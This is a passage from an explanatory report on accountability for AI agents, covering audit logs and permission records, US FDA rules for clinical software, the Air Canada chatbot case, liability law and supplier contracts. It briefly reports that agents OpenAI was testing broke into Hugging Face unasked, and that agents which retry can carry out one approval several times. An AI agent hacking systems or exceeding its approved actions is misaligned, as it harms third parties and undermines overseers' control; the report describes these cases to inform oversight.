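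*PACE* (2026) proposes a fuller record of authority. Its software turns an authenticated request into a permission limited by purpose, resource, arguments, budget, expiry date and the number of times one agent may pass it to another. The runtime saves a fixed copy of the call before checking it, so the model can't alter a value afterwards. An auditor can then recheck the decision from the log without rerunning the agent, whose model may respond differently the second time.

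The number of executions needs its own field because agents retry. If the payment service sends a refund but fails to confirm it, the agent may try again and send a second one, which the FAQ would support just as well as the first. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that retries or restarts after a crash can carry out one approval several times, each time with a fresh single-use token. Whoever issues the approval must therefore keep a permanent count of its uses.

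*Agent libOS* (2026) proposes a runtime that links model calls, permissions, human approvals and external effects in a single record. It warns that a complete record does not show that an action was safe or that the model reasoned correctly. The runtime also records which documents it left out of the prompt and why, for example because they didn't fit. An investigator could then check whether a model that violated a policy had received that policy in its prompt.

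### Reconstructing a decision

In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) asks what evidence an organisation needs to reconstruct an automated decision after something goes wrong. He distinguishes proof that the organisation followed a process from evidence for judging whether the process was adequate. A log entry showing that the refund passed its permission check proves that the shop applied its 200-dollar limit. To judge whether that was the right check, an auditor needs to know what else the system could have checked and what information it had.

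His record has six parts: the decision's context, logic and boundary, signs of its quality, any override, and its timing. The underlying schema, from *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026), includes what triggered the decision, the version of each input, the settings in force, the policy evaluation and the level of authorisation. For the refund, the saved settings would show that the permission check had no date rule.

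Solozobov then rates four types of system by how many of the six parts each produces without extra logging.

| Type of system | Parts available without extra logging |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5 |
| Machine learning combined with fixed rules | 3 |
| Machine learning with a human reviewer | 1 |
| AI agents that delegate to one another | 0 |

Combining machine learning with rules scores higher than adding a reviewer, even though it involves less human judgement. Rules leave a record of explicit thresholds and reasons for escalation, whereas reviewers may use their own criteria. If this is right, putting the 30-day rule into the shop's refund tool would stop the mistake and leave better evidence than hiring a clerk would.

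The score of zero applies only to systems in which one agent divides a task among others, which may delegate further. Solozobov excludes simpler single agents with fixed tools, so the shop's system may do better. In the systems he covers, the decision doesn't happen at a single moment that can be logged, the evidence is scattered across separate logs, and the coordinating agent has nominal authority but can't see how the others reached their results.

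He proposes that every agent log the task it received, the limits on its authority, what it delegated and what it produced, with shared identifiers so that an investigator can connect the logs. Even then, he expects only partial evidence for four of the six parts, because the model's internal logic would remain inaccessible and its decision boundary would leave no record. An agent's own account of its reasons would also need support from checks run by ordinary code. If one of the agents is a commercial model, its vendor may refuse to supply the records, which leaves the deployer with the same problem as at LAAF's layer 1.

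Solozobov bases the ratings on his own judgement of types of system, and reports no empirical tests of them or of his proposals. He also uses "boundary" inconsistently. In the schema it means connections with other systems, but in most of the ratings it means the cut-off between one outcome and another. He rates override records for agents as unrecoverable whatever logging a developer adds, yet predicts that the extra logging he proposes would partly recover them. The general ordering is plausible, but the exact scores deserve little weight.

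His warning about bad inputs is more persuasive. A log records what the system received, even if that input was wrong. In his fraud example, outdated data lowers a transaction's risk score from 0.85 to 0.62, below the threshold for review, so nobody checks it and its record looks like that of any honest payment. Wrong refunds can go unnoticed in the same way. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may complain, but one who is wrongly paid on day 40 has no reason to, so the shop could keep making mistaken payments without its log showing anything amiss.

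### Recording the version of a document

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the documents. It presents an open specification, with working software, for a document store that gives agents only published material. In its stricter mode, someone other than the author must approve each version, and every document has a named steward. Whenever an agent reads a document, the software logs the document's address, version, author, last edit and time of access, along with a number that identifies the state of the whole store at that moment.

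To make tampering visible, the software calculates a fingerprint for each version:

$$h_n = \text{SHA-256}(h_{n-1} : c_n : n : a_n : t_n)$$

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a short code, or fingerprint. Here c is the fingerprint of the content, n is the version number, a is the editor and t is the time of the edit. Each version's fingerprint is calculated partly from the previous one, so changing an old version invalidates its fingerprint and all the later ones. The method detects changes but doesn't prevent them. Someone who controlled every file could recalculate the whole chain, so an auditor would want a copy of the latest fingerprint kept elsewhere. Sulpovar and colleagues plan tests of tamper detection but have not reported any.

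They have reported three other tests, all on artificial documents.

| Test | ContextNest | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, no outdated documents | 80% correct | Keyword search: 90% |
| 30 questions about facts that had changed | 97% correct | Keyword search including old versions: 93%; current versions only: 90% |
| 50 questions, each repeated 20 times | Same documents every time for all 50 | Keyword search: all 50; similarity search: 10 |

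In the 30-question test, the percentages correspond to 29, 28 and 27 correct answers. The search that excluded old versions did worst, so excluding them cannot explain ContextNest's lead. Part of its advantage came from tags. For a question about what defines the most serious class of incident, ContextNest's tags led straight to the right manual, which both keyword searches missed. On one question, the search that included old versions returned a superseded technical standard, and the model confidently gave the old answer, which is the failure the test was designed to find. This shows that the problem can occur, but the test is too small to measure how much ContextNest helps. A language model marked the answers, and the team has not yet checked its marking against people's.

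ContextNest's clearer benefit in the two accuracy tests was that it gave the model about a third as much text to process as keyword search did.

The repeatability test also included a similarity search of the general kind that Lewis and colleagues used. For 40 of the 50 questions, this search returned different documents on different runs. The average overlap between two sets of results was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The team chose settings to expose this instability, including rebuilding the index in a new order after every five runs. Ordinary keyword search was as stable as ContextNest.

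Sulpovar and colleagues go too far in concluding that such an unstable search cannot support traceability. An auditor doesn't need to repeat a search if the log shows which passages it returned, and ContextNest itself keeps such a log when it passes a query to an outside search tool. Sulpovar also has a financial interest in PromptOwl, the company that owns the software, which is another reason to want independent tests.

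ContextNest might not have prevented the mistaken refund. It can exclude an old version of the policy, but the FAQ is a separate document that nobody withdrew, so its latest version would still count as published. The log would at least show that the page was three years old and who was responsible for it. It would not show whether the system had the right to pay, because Sulpovar and colleagues limit ContextNest to the knowledge behind an action and leave authorisation to future work. The shop would have to record the limit, the credential, the call and the change in the account through its own runtime.

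## US rules on software that advises doctors

Under LAAF, a hospital should record who reviewed a generated text and what power that person had to overrule it. In the United States, whether the law treats software as a medical device depends partly on whether a doctor can review its advice, so a similar question arises before a hospital buys the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat disease, and may require clearance or approval before a developer sells it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software from the legal definition of a device, including certain clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients. To qualify for this exclusion, a program must advise a professional who can check the basis for its recommendations.

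### The four conditions

A program must meet all four conditions in the Act. The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them.

| Condition in the Act | The FDA's reading | Software that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Its intended purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system | One blood glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern | A program that highlights abnormalities in a scan |
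| 2. Its intended purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines | The information must come from well-understood, accepted sources | A program that recommends treatments from a file of a patient's genetic variants |
| 3. Its intended purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition | It offers options, and does not issue a specific directive or replace the professional's judgement | An insulin calculator for patients |
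| 4. Its intended purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them in diagnosing or treating an individual patient | It explains its inputs, sources, methods and limits in plain language, and the professional has time to consider them | An alarm for sepsis or stroke |

The Act is law, whereas the FDA's reading binds neither the public nor the agency itself.

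Two of the FDA's examples show how much the fourth condition can matter. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It gives the doctor the full reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it is exempt. Another ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the matching studies, so the FDA considers it a device.

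### The January 2026 revision

The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026. It makes a minor correction to a version issued on 6 January, which replaced the guidance of 2022. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) describes three changes:

- The FDA now considers urgency mainly under independent review (condition 4), where it used to be a reason to fail condition 3.
- If only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends only that option, provided it meets the other conditions.
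- Developers can explain their methods in less detail, as long as the intended user can understand the basis of the recommendation.

Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) argues that the agency has widened the range of software that professionals can use without device regulation by dropping urgency and automation from condition 3. The effect is probably small for urgent software, because the guidance keeps both factors under condition 4, and software for a critical, time-sensitive decision still fails that condition. For example, the new policy on single recommendations can cover a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

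The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size. The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods a developer might use, and does not discuss software that calls tools.

### Why the exemption makes sense for advice

A doctor can look up a dose in a textbook without the FDA having approved the textbook. The doctor is trained to judge whether the advice fits the patient, can read the evidence behind it, and decides what to prescribe. If a program does the same job and shows its sources, it seems reasonable to treat it similarly.

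The exemption relies on all four assumptions behind rules for advice. The Act states almost directly that a person reviews the output and can see its basis. The other two assumptions are implicit, since a professional who doesn't rely primarily on a recommendation can reject it and is the one who then treats the patient.

The FDA recommends that developers keep drug information up to date, display its source prominently and give users a way to reach the current version. This advice also addresses the problem of the shop's outdated FAQ, because a doctor could then catch an error that a faithfulness score would miss.

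### One dose in three versions

Suppose a doctor at an outpatient clinic asks a system for the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The system retrieves the hospital's guideline and the patient's record, and settles on 10 milligrams a day. The guideline halves the dose for patients with poor kidney function. This patient's latest blood test shows poor kidney function, but the system has used an older, normal result. The correct dose is 5 milligrams. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

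In the first version, the system displays its recommendation. It probably meets conditions 1 and 2, because it uses a guideline and a single laboratory result. It can meet condition 4 if it shows the guideline's version and the date of the blood test, which would give the doctor a fair chance of spotting the error.

Condition 3 is harder to meet. The FDA accepts a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, but a single dose looks like the "specific" treatment output that it excludes. The new enforcement policy may help, because one of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider. A single dose seems comparable, though the FDA does not say so in the guidance. The software would still legally be a device, and the developer would be relying on the FDA's stated intention not to enforce the rules.

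In the second version, the system fills in an order for 10 milligrams and the doctor signs it. The guidance has no example of exactly this, but it exempts standard sets of orders from which a professional can choose, and it extends the enforcement policy to a draft treatment plan that a professional should review, revise and finalise. A draft order could reasonably be treated the same way. But the doctor now has to intervene to stop the wrong dose, whereas in the first version the doctor had to write the order. If the signing screen shows only the drug, the dose and a button, it is hard to see how the software enables the doctor to review the basis for the order.

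In the third version, the system orders the drug itself through a write call to the hospital's record system. This almost certainly fails conditions 3 and 4, because no professional receives a recommendation or reviews its basis before the order goes through. This is an inference from the wording of the Act, since the guidance gives no example of software that places orders.

| Condition | Recommends the dose | Drafts the order | Places the order |
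|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Probably met | Met on the FDA's reading, which looks at inputs; doubtful on the Act's wording |
| 3. Recommendation to a professional | Met by a list of options; a single dose may depend on enforcement policy | Probably the same | Not met |
| 4. Independent review | Met if the basis is clear and the decision is not urgent | Depends on the signing screen | Not met |

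A developer could argue only weakly that a professional reviews the order because a pharmacist, whom the FDA counts as a health professional, sees it before dispensing the drug. The pharmacist receives an instruction, and the FDA says a recommendation must not be one. The pharmacist may also see neither the guideline nor the blood test.

A better argument is that the system has two functions, one that gives advice and one that only transmits an order. According to the FDA's summary of the Cures Act, the law separately excludes software that transfers data, so the developer could claim that neither function is a device. But the function that chooses the dose still fails condition 3, because its advice goes to another program instead of to a professional. Software that fails the exemption is a device only if it also meets the general definition, which software that chooses and orders a treatment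 probably does.

### Whether doctors check the basis

Each condition concerns what the software is *intended* to do, so a program can meet condition 4 even if most doctors never open the guideline. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing, but it sets no minimum for how often users must examine the evidence or catch mistakes.

The FDA defines automation bias as people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. It says this bias can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency expects the bias to increase when there is little time to consider other information.

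The FDA's revised guidance offers little evidence for its concern about automation bias. It supports this concern with a single paper, presented at an aerospace conference in 2004, and cites no experiment on doctors who use language models. In a letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024), which handles health policy, a senator had already asked the FDA what evidence on automation bias it had reviewed and whether any reports of patient harm supported its concern. The revised guidance does little to answer those questions.

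The guidance also does not establish that doctors usually check the recommendations. A useful experiment would give doctors a mix of correct and wrong recommendations during ordinary work and record how often they opened the source and how often they rejected the wrong ones. It would also need to vary their workload. The FDA's exempt examples assume a professional with "sufficient time and training", but the hospital decides how many patients that person sees. Software that a doctor can check comfortably in a quiet clinic may get only six seconds of attention on a crowded ward.

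Doctors may also be unable to check some recommendations. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, asked whether the Act had set a workable standard and whether software could provide explanations that a doctor would understand. Retrieval partly helps, because a doctor can compare a dose with the guideline. It helps less when the recommendation depends on how a model weighed 40 pages of medical history.

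### Clinical software that acts

In August 2026, the FDA began asking how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including systems that take actions. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, which the agency distinguishes from draft or final guidance. The paper changes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

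*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) suggests assessing software on two scales. One measures the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output. The other measures what the software does and has four levels: giving non-directive information, directing action, taking action under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. A system that displays a dose would probably belong at the second level. One that drafts an order falls somewhere between the second and third, and one that places the order would be at the fourth unless a professional supervises it.

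Risk depends on the consequences of the software's actions as well as its autonomy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA paper describes software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection as less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even though both act autonomously. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, also describes proposed tests of whether an agent detects that a tool has failed and whether it stops for a person before an irreversible action.

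The FDA has not said which of these systems are devices. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), care coordination, clinical documentation and patient outreach may fall outside the agency's jurisdiction, while an agent that controls another device or takes clinically significant action could fall within it. This boundary may be hard to apply, because an outreach agent that cancels the wrong follow-up appointment could delay treatment without making a clinical recommendation.

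Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a chatbot might begin with general information and become more directive as the exchange continues. The same product could then satisfy condition 3 early in a conversation but fail it later. Hall Render reports that the FDA also suggests that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make a directive answer less directive.

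Accounts differ on whether any such product is already on the market. MedTech Dive reports that no marketed device uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics says the FDA cleared one in December 2025, UpDoc, which wraps a conversational model around a fixed protocol. They could both be right if MedTech Dive counts only devices in which the model makes the medical decision. In UpDoc, as Innolitics describes it, the protocol makes that decision, much as a refund tool might check the date itself instead of relying on the model.

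### The argument over the exemption

Supporters of the exemption emphasise the drawbacks of regulating useful advice. The hospital federation FAH (2020) told the FDA that Congress wanted to avoid over-regulating technologies that change quickly and could improve care. Some critics thought the agency's 2022 guidance ignored that aim. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts their argument that the guidance imposed conditions the Act did not contain and discouraged new products. Regulation can also do harm if a developer cannot afford the approval process and a doctor therefore never gets a warning about a dangerous drug combination.

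They can also point out that the exemption already excludes software that places orders, the most worrying case, so Congress does not need to abolish the exemption to regulate that software. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to keep software that is not legally a device out of the framework.

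The case against the exemption is strongest for software that drafts orders. Its developer can show the guideline, describe the method and state that a professional makes the decision, while the hospital uses the software to process orders faster than anyone can read them. If the software is exempt, the FDA does not review it before sale, so the agency may have no evidence of how often doctors miss its mistakes. The doctor is still easy to blame for having signed the order, which fits Elish's concept of a moral crumple zone.

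A reasonable compromise would keep the exemption for software that displays advice and expect more from developers whose software prepares an action for a doctor to sign. They could run a usability test with planted errors, such as the old kidney result, and publish how many the doctors caught. The FDA could recommend this in guidance, but requiring it might take a change to the Act, because Congress based the exemption on what the software is for. Critics who thought the 2022 guidance went beyond the statute would probably say the same of a required catch rate.

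## Air Canada's chatbot and liability for what a system says or does

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer to a passenger's question about funeral travel. The passenger could have checked the answer by following a link to the airline's policy, but the tribunal decided that this was unnecessary. By contrast, the American exemption for clinical software depends on whether a doctor can check the advice.

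### The wrong advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

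Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for 794.98 Canadian dollars and, five days later, a flight home for 845.38. An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about 380 dollars each way. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, a day before the flight home, and the airline refused. In February a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

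Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for itself, and called it "a remarkable submission". People often attribute that claim to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

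### What Moffatt had to prove

Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, a claim for loss caused by a careless and misleading statement. The claim has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, which Rivers found in the relationship between a business and a consumer. Its statement must be untrue, inaccurate or misleading, as the 90-day answer was. It must have made the statement negligently, and Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. The customer must have reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result.

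Reliance connects the statement to the loss. Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full price, and Rivers accepted this partly because Moffatt had asked about the fares beforehand and pursued the refund afterwards. A passenger who had read the policy page before buying would probably have lost the case.

The airline said Moffatt could have found the correct rule through the link. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. So showing the source did not protect the airline, though it counts in a developer's favour under the FDA's guidance. The difference is reasonable, because a doctor is trained to judge a recommendation and a passenger can't know which of two official answers is out of date.

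Rivers calculated the loss by subtracting what both tickets would have cost at 380 dollars plus taxes and charges from the price paid. He arrived at 650.88 dollars, but the amounts he lists for each ticket give 670.88. He had made two ten-dollar errors in the addition, both in the airline's favour. Interest and tribunal fees brought the order to 812.02 dollars.

The decision is a weak precedent. In a message to a mailing list for lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it low-level and rather superficially analysed. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline, which relied on contract terms it never produced. Sookman (2024) reads the decision as a small extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools, but the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used.

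All four assumptions behind rules for advice held, at least formally. Moffatt read the answer before it had any effect, could open its source, was free to ignore it, and bought the tickets himself. The tribunal avoided the problem of many hands by treating the airline as a single actor.

### If the chatbot had acted

Suppose instead that the passenger asks for a bereavement fare to Toronto, and a system with access to the passenger's saved card buys a full-price ticket because it has retrieved the wrong rule, under which the passenger could get a refund later. Or suppose the system pays a refund to someone who has already travelled and isn't entitled to one.

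| Element | System buys the wrong ticket | System pays a refund that is not due |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Still owed to the passenger | Hardly matters, since the passenger gains |
| Misleading statement | Perhaps none: the confirmation may be accurate | Perhaps "you are eligible", but it does the passenger no harm |
| Negligence | Lies in how the airline built and tested the system | The same |
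| Reasonable reliance | The passenger made no decision based on a statement | None needed for the payment to happen |
| Resulting loss | Comes from the purchase itself | Falls on the airline |

A lawyer could still pursue the claim over the ticket by arguing that the passenger relied on the airline to handle the purchase properly. Canadian courts recognise claims for carelessly performed services. Such a claim concerns how the airline carried out the task, so the evidence would have to cover the permissions and tests behind the purchase as well as the wording on the screen.

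If the system has already paid the refund, the airline has to claim the money back from the customer. Courts generally let a payer recover a mistaken payment, though a recipient who has spent it in good faith may have a defence. The airline would also have to explain why its own system confirmed the payment.

### Contracts that nobody read

If an American airline's system sold the ticket, the lack of human review would probably not invalidate the contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that Proskauer says every state except New York has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. Baker McKenzie (2026) quotes the E-SIGN Act's definition of an electronic agent, which includes a program that acts "without review or action by an individual", and considers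 it broad enough to cover modern AI agents.

E-SIGN protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound, and other law decides when it is. Attribution is easy for an airline's own sales system but harder for a passenger's AI assistant that books the wrong flight. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) raises this problem with a purchasing agent that fills a gap in its instructions and leaves its user paying for 100 self-heating mugs of matcha tea.

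Under UETA, an individual who makes an error when dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must report the error promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out that a company can't avoid this rule with a contract that makes the consumer solely liable for the system's errors. It recommends confirmation prompts and limits on purchase size.

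The rule fits a passenger who types the wrong date. It doesn't clearly fit the wrong ticket above, because the airline's system made the error, not the passenger. That passenger would have to rely on the general law of mistake or on one of the claims below.

### Agency, negligence and defective products

The booking system is an agent in ordinary speech, but probably not under American agency law. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of that law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was acting for their own purposes, but an airline can't make that argument about an instrument.

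A software supplier, however, can be an agent because it is a company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue the theory that a supplier of AI hiring software was the employer's agent and could be liable for discrimination. Agency also brings a high standard of care, and Stanford Law School suggests that suppliers of AI purchasing agents may prefer contracts that call the suppliers independent contractors.

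A negligence claim would depend on whether the airline took reasonable care in letting the system buy tickets. The passenger's lawyer would ask whether the airline had tested the system with contradictory policy pages, and why it showed no confirmation screen. A record of the tool call and the retrieved passages would be important evidence. But courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and negligent misrepresentation is one of the established exceptions. A passenger who cannot point to a misleading statement may therefore be unable to bring the claim that Moffatt brought, even though the system did more than Air Canada's chatbot.

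Product liability usually makes a manufacturer responsible for defects in its product. American courts have begun to apply it to AI. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. The court did not decide whether the product was defective. Product liability mainly covers injury and damage to property, so it would rarely help someone who had overpaid for a flight.

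### New rules and proposals

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, would block the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

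The law therefore removes one defense but creates no new claim, so the passenger still has to prove negligence or something similar. The airline can still blame the model provider, and the provider can blame the airline for leaving a wrong policy in its document store. Baker Botts fairly calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It covers harm from a chatbot's answer as well as from a purchase, so a court does not have to decide when an output becomes an action.

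The revised EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

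The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. A family could therefore claim under it if an agent erased their photographs, but a company could not claim for a deleted business database, and a passenger could not claim for a fare that was 650 dollars too high. Under the directive's recitals, information is not itself a product, so a wrong policy page is harder to challenge than software that acts wrongly.

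Liability falls first on the manufacturer, which can include the maker of a defective component. The directive usually doesn't cover a deployer that only uses the software, but a deployer that substantially modifies the software outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as a manufacturer.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill called the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. Such a case is hard to prosecute under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, because the law generally requires intent and the company may not have known what its agents were doing.

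According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend that law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to set up reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop violations.

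The bill is limited to hacking, so it would not cover a mistaken booking or refund made with the airline's own credentials. Hawley's earlier proposal with Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, comes closer to covering such mistakes. It would classify AI systems as products and allow claims when they cause harm, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025).

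Neither proposal was law when Dickinson Wright surveyed the field on 9 November 2026. Reports differ on whether the senators had formally introduced the newer bill or only announced it. Graham (2026) uses "introduced" in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, described it as unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

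### What supplier contracts say

An airline that has to compensate a passenger may want to recover the money from its model provider, but their contract will probably make that difficult. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are an example, although they don't use the phrase "solely responsible".

| Subject | What the terms provide |
|---|---|
| Checking outputs | The customer must evaluate whether they suit its purpose, and where human review is appropriate, before using or sharing them |
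| Use of the account | The customer is responsible for all activity under it |
| Accuracy | Anthropic gives no warranty that outputs are accurate or free of errors |
| Claims by outsiders against the customer | Anthropic defends the customer only against intellectual property claims |
| Claims by outsiders against Anthropic | The customer defends Anthropic if they relate to the customer's data or to certain prohibited uses |
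| Damages | Neither side can recover lost profits or other indirect losses, and the limit is the fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for the duties to defend |

In this table, the customer is the airline. If its system makes the same mistake with 200 passengers and each wins 650.88 dollars, the airline owes 130,176 dollars. If it paid 20,000 dollars in fees over the past year, it can recover at most 20,000 dollars from Anthropic, and only if it shows that Anthropic is liable. If a passenger sues Anthropic directly, the airline may have to pay for Anthropic's defence, because the airline supplied the wrong policy page as data.

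The duty to evaluate outputs before using them suits a chatbot whose answers an employee can read. When the output is a tool call that the runtime executes immediately, the airline can only evaluate in advance, through tests and permission checks. The clause on account activity then applies to any calls those checks miss. Anthropic's consumer terms address actions more directly, making the user responsible for "all Actions". For trial versions, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* reduce the limit on damages to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower.

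Other suppliers use stronger wording. Dickinson Wright quotes updated terms from a large, unnamed provider that make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The provider is probably Meta, whose updated terms place responsibility for AI errors entirely on customers, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. Meta postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November 2026. The Rio Times' *What Meta's New Terms Actually Say* reports that courts in Oslo and São Paulo suspended them, at least in part, for the organisations that sued. Those disputes concerned Meta's collection of website content, not liability for errors.

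OpenAI's terms for its ChatGPT Business Hub include a release, in which the customer gives up certain claims against the company. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that after criticism in November 2026, OpenAI narrowed the release to claims arising from the customer's Business Agent, a chatbot for that business. Those are the claims a business would most want to keep. Many contracts are less specific, and Lathrop GPM's *What Are Agentic AI Systems?* found mostly standard disclaimers in the agent platform contracts it reviewed.

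None of this binds the passenger, who never signed the supplier's contract. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, says the same of consumers and regulators generally, and adds that courts may scrutinise a disclaimer by a company that in practice designed or controlled the agent.

### Who should pay

The case for making the deployer liable is mostly practical. The airline wrote the policy, chose the documents, connected the payment tool and set its limits, and the model provider may have seen none of this. The passenger also knows the airline's name. Moffatt probably would not have pursued a claim for 650 dollars if that had first required finding out whose model ran the chatbot.

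But deployers can't fix everything. A small company can't inspect or retrain the model it rents, and it usually has to accept the supplier's terms as written. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation non-profit METR, told a Senate hearing that detailed human supervision of agents is often impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

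Hawley argues that providers should be liable because AI is a product, and whoever makes a product recklessly should pay for the harm it causes. A provider can also fix a fault once for every deployer, and may know about dangerous capabilities that its customers cannot discover. RedState replies that liability belongs to whoever commits the act, and compares the bill to charging a carmaker with robbery because the robbers drove off in its car. It also warns that heavy penalties could slow American companies in their competition with China.

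The comparison fits a criminal who directs an agent to steal, but it fits poorly when an agent breaks into a system unasked, because no one is in the robber's position. It also fails for the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI built the agents and set them running.

It makes the most sense to divide liability between the airline and the model's provider, as long as the passenger doesn't have to work out each one's share. The airline should pay the passenger in full, then recover a share from the provider if the fault lay in the model. AB 316 leaves room for this by allowing evidence of other parties' fault, and Hawley and Murphy's bill sets separate tests for operators and developers. But a limit on damages in the supply contract can leave the airline with most of the bill even when the provider was mostly to blame. The EU directive forbids contracts that limit a manufacturer's liability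 to an injured person, but this doesn't help a business recover money from its supplier.

Legislators could restrict such limits where the provider knew of a fault and did not disclose it. That would matter for large losses, but the deployer will pay for small ones anyway, because under Anthropic's terms a Canadian airline would have to take a 650-dollar dispute to arbitration in San Francisco.

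## τ-Banking, a test that joins document search to account changes

A passenger who sues over a wrongly booked ticket may have to show that the airline tested its booking system carelessly. Such a system is hard to test well because the tester has to check which rules the system found, what it told the customer and what it changed. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) introduced τ-Banking, a simulated bank where an AI agent must find the bank's rules in a document store and follow them when changing customers' accounts. Most earlier tests covered either document search or tool use.

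### The simulated bank

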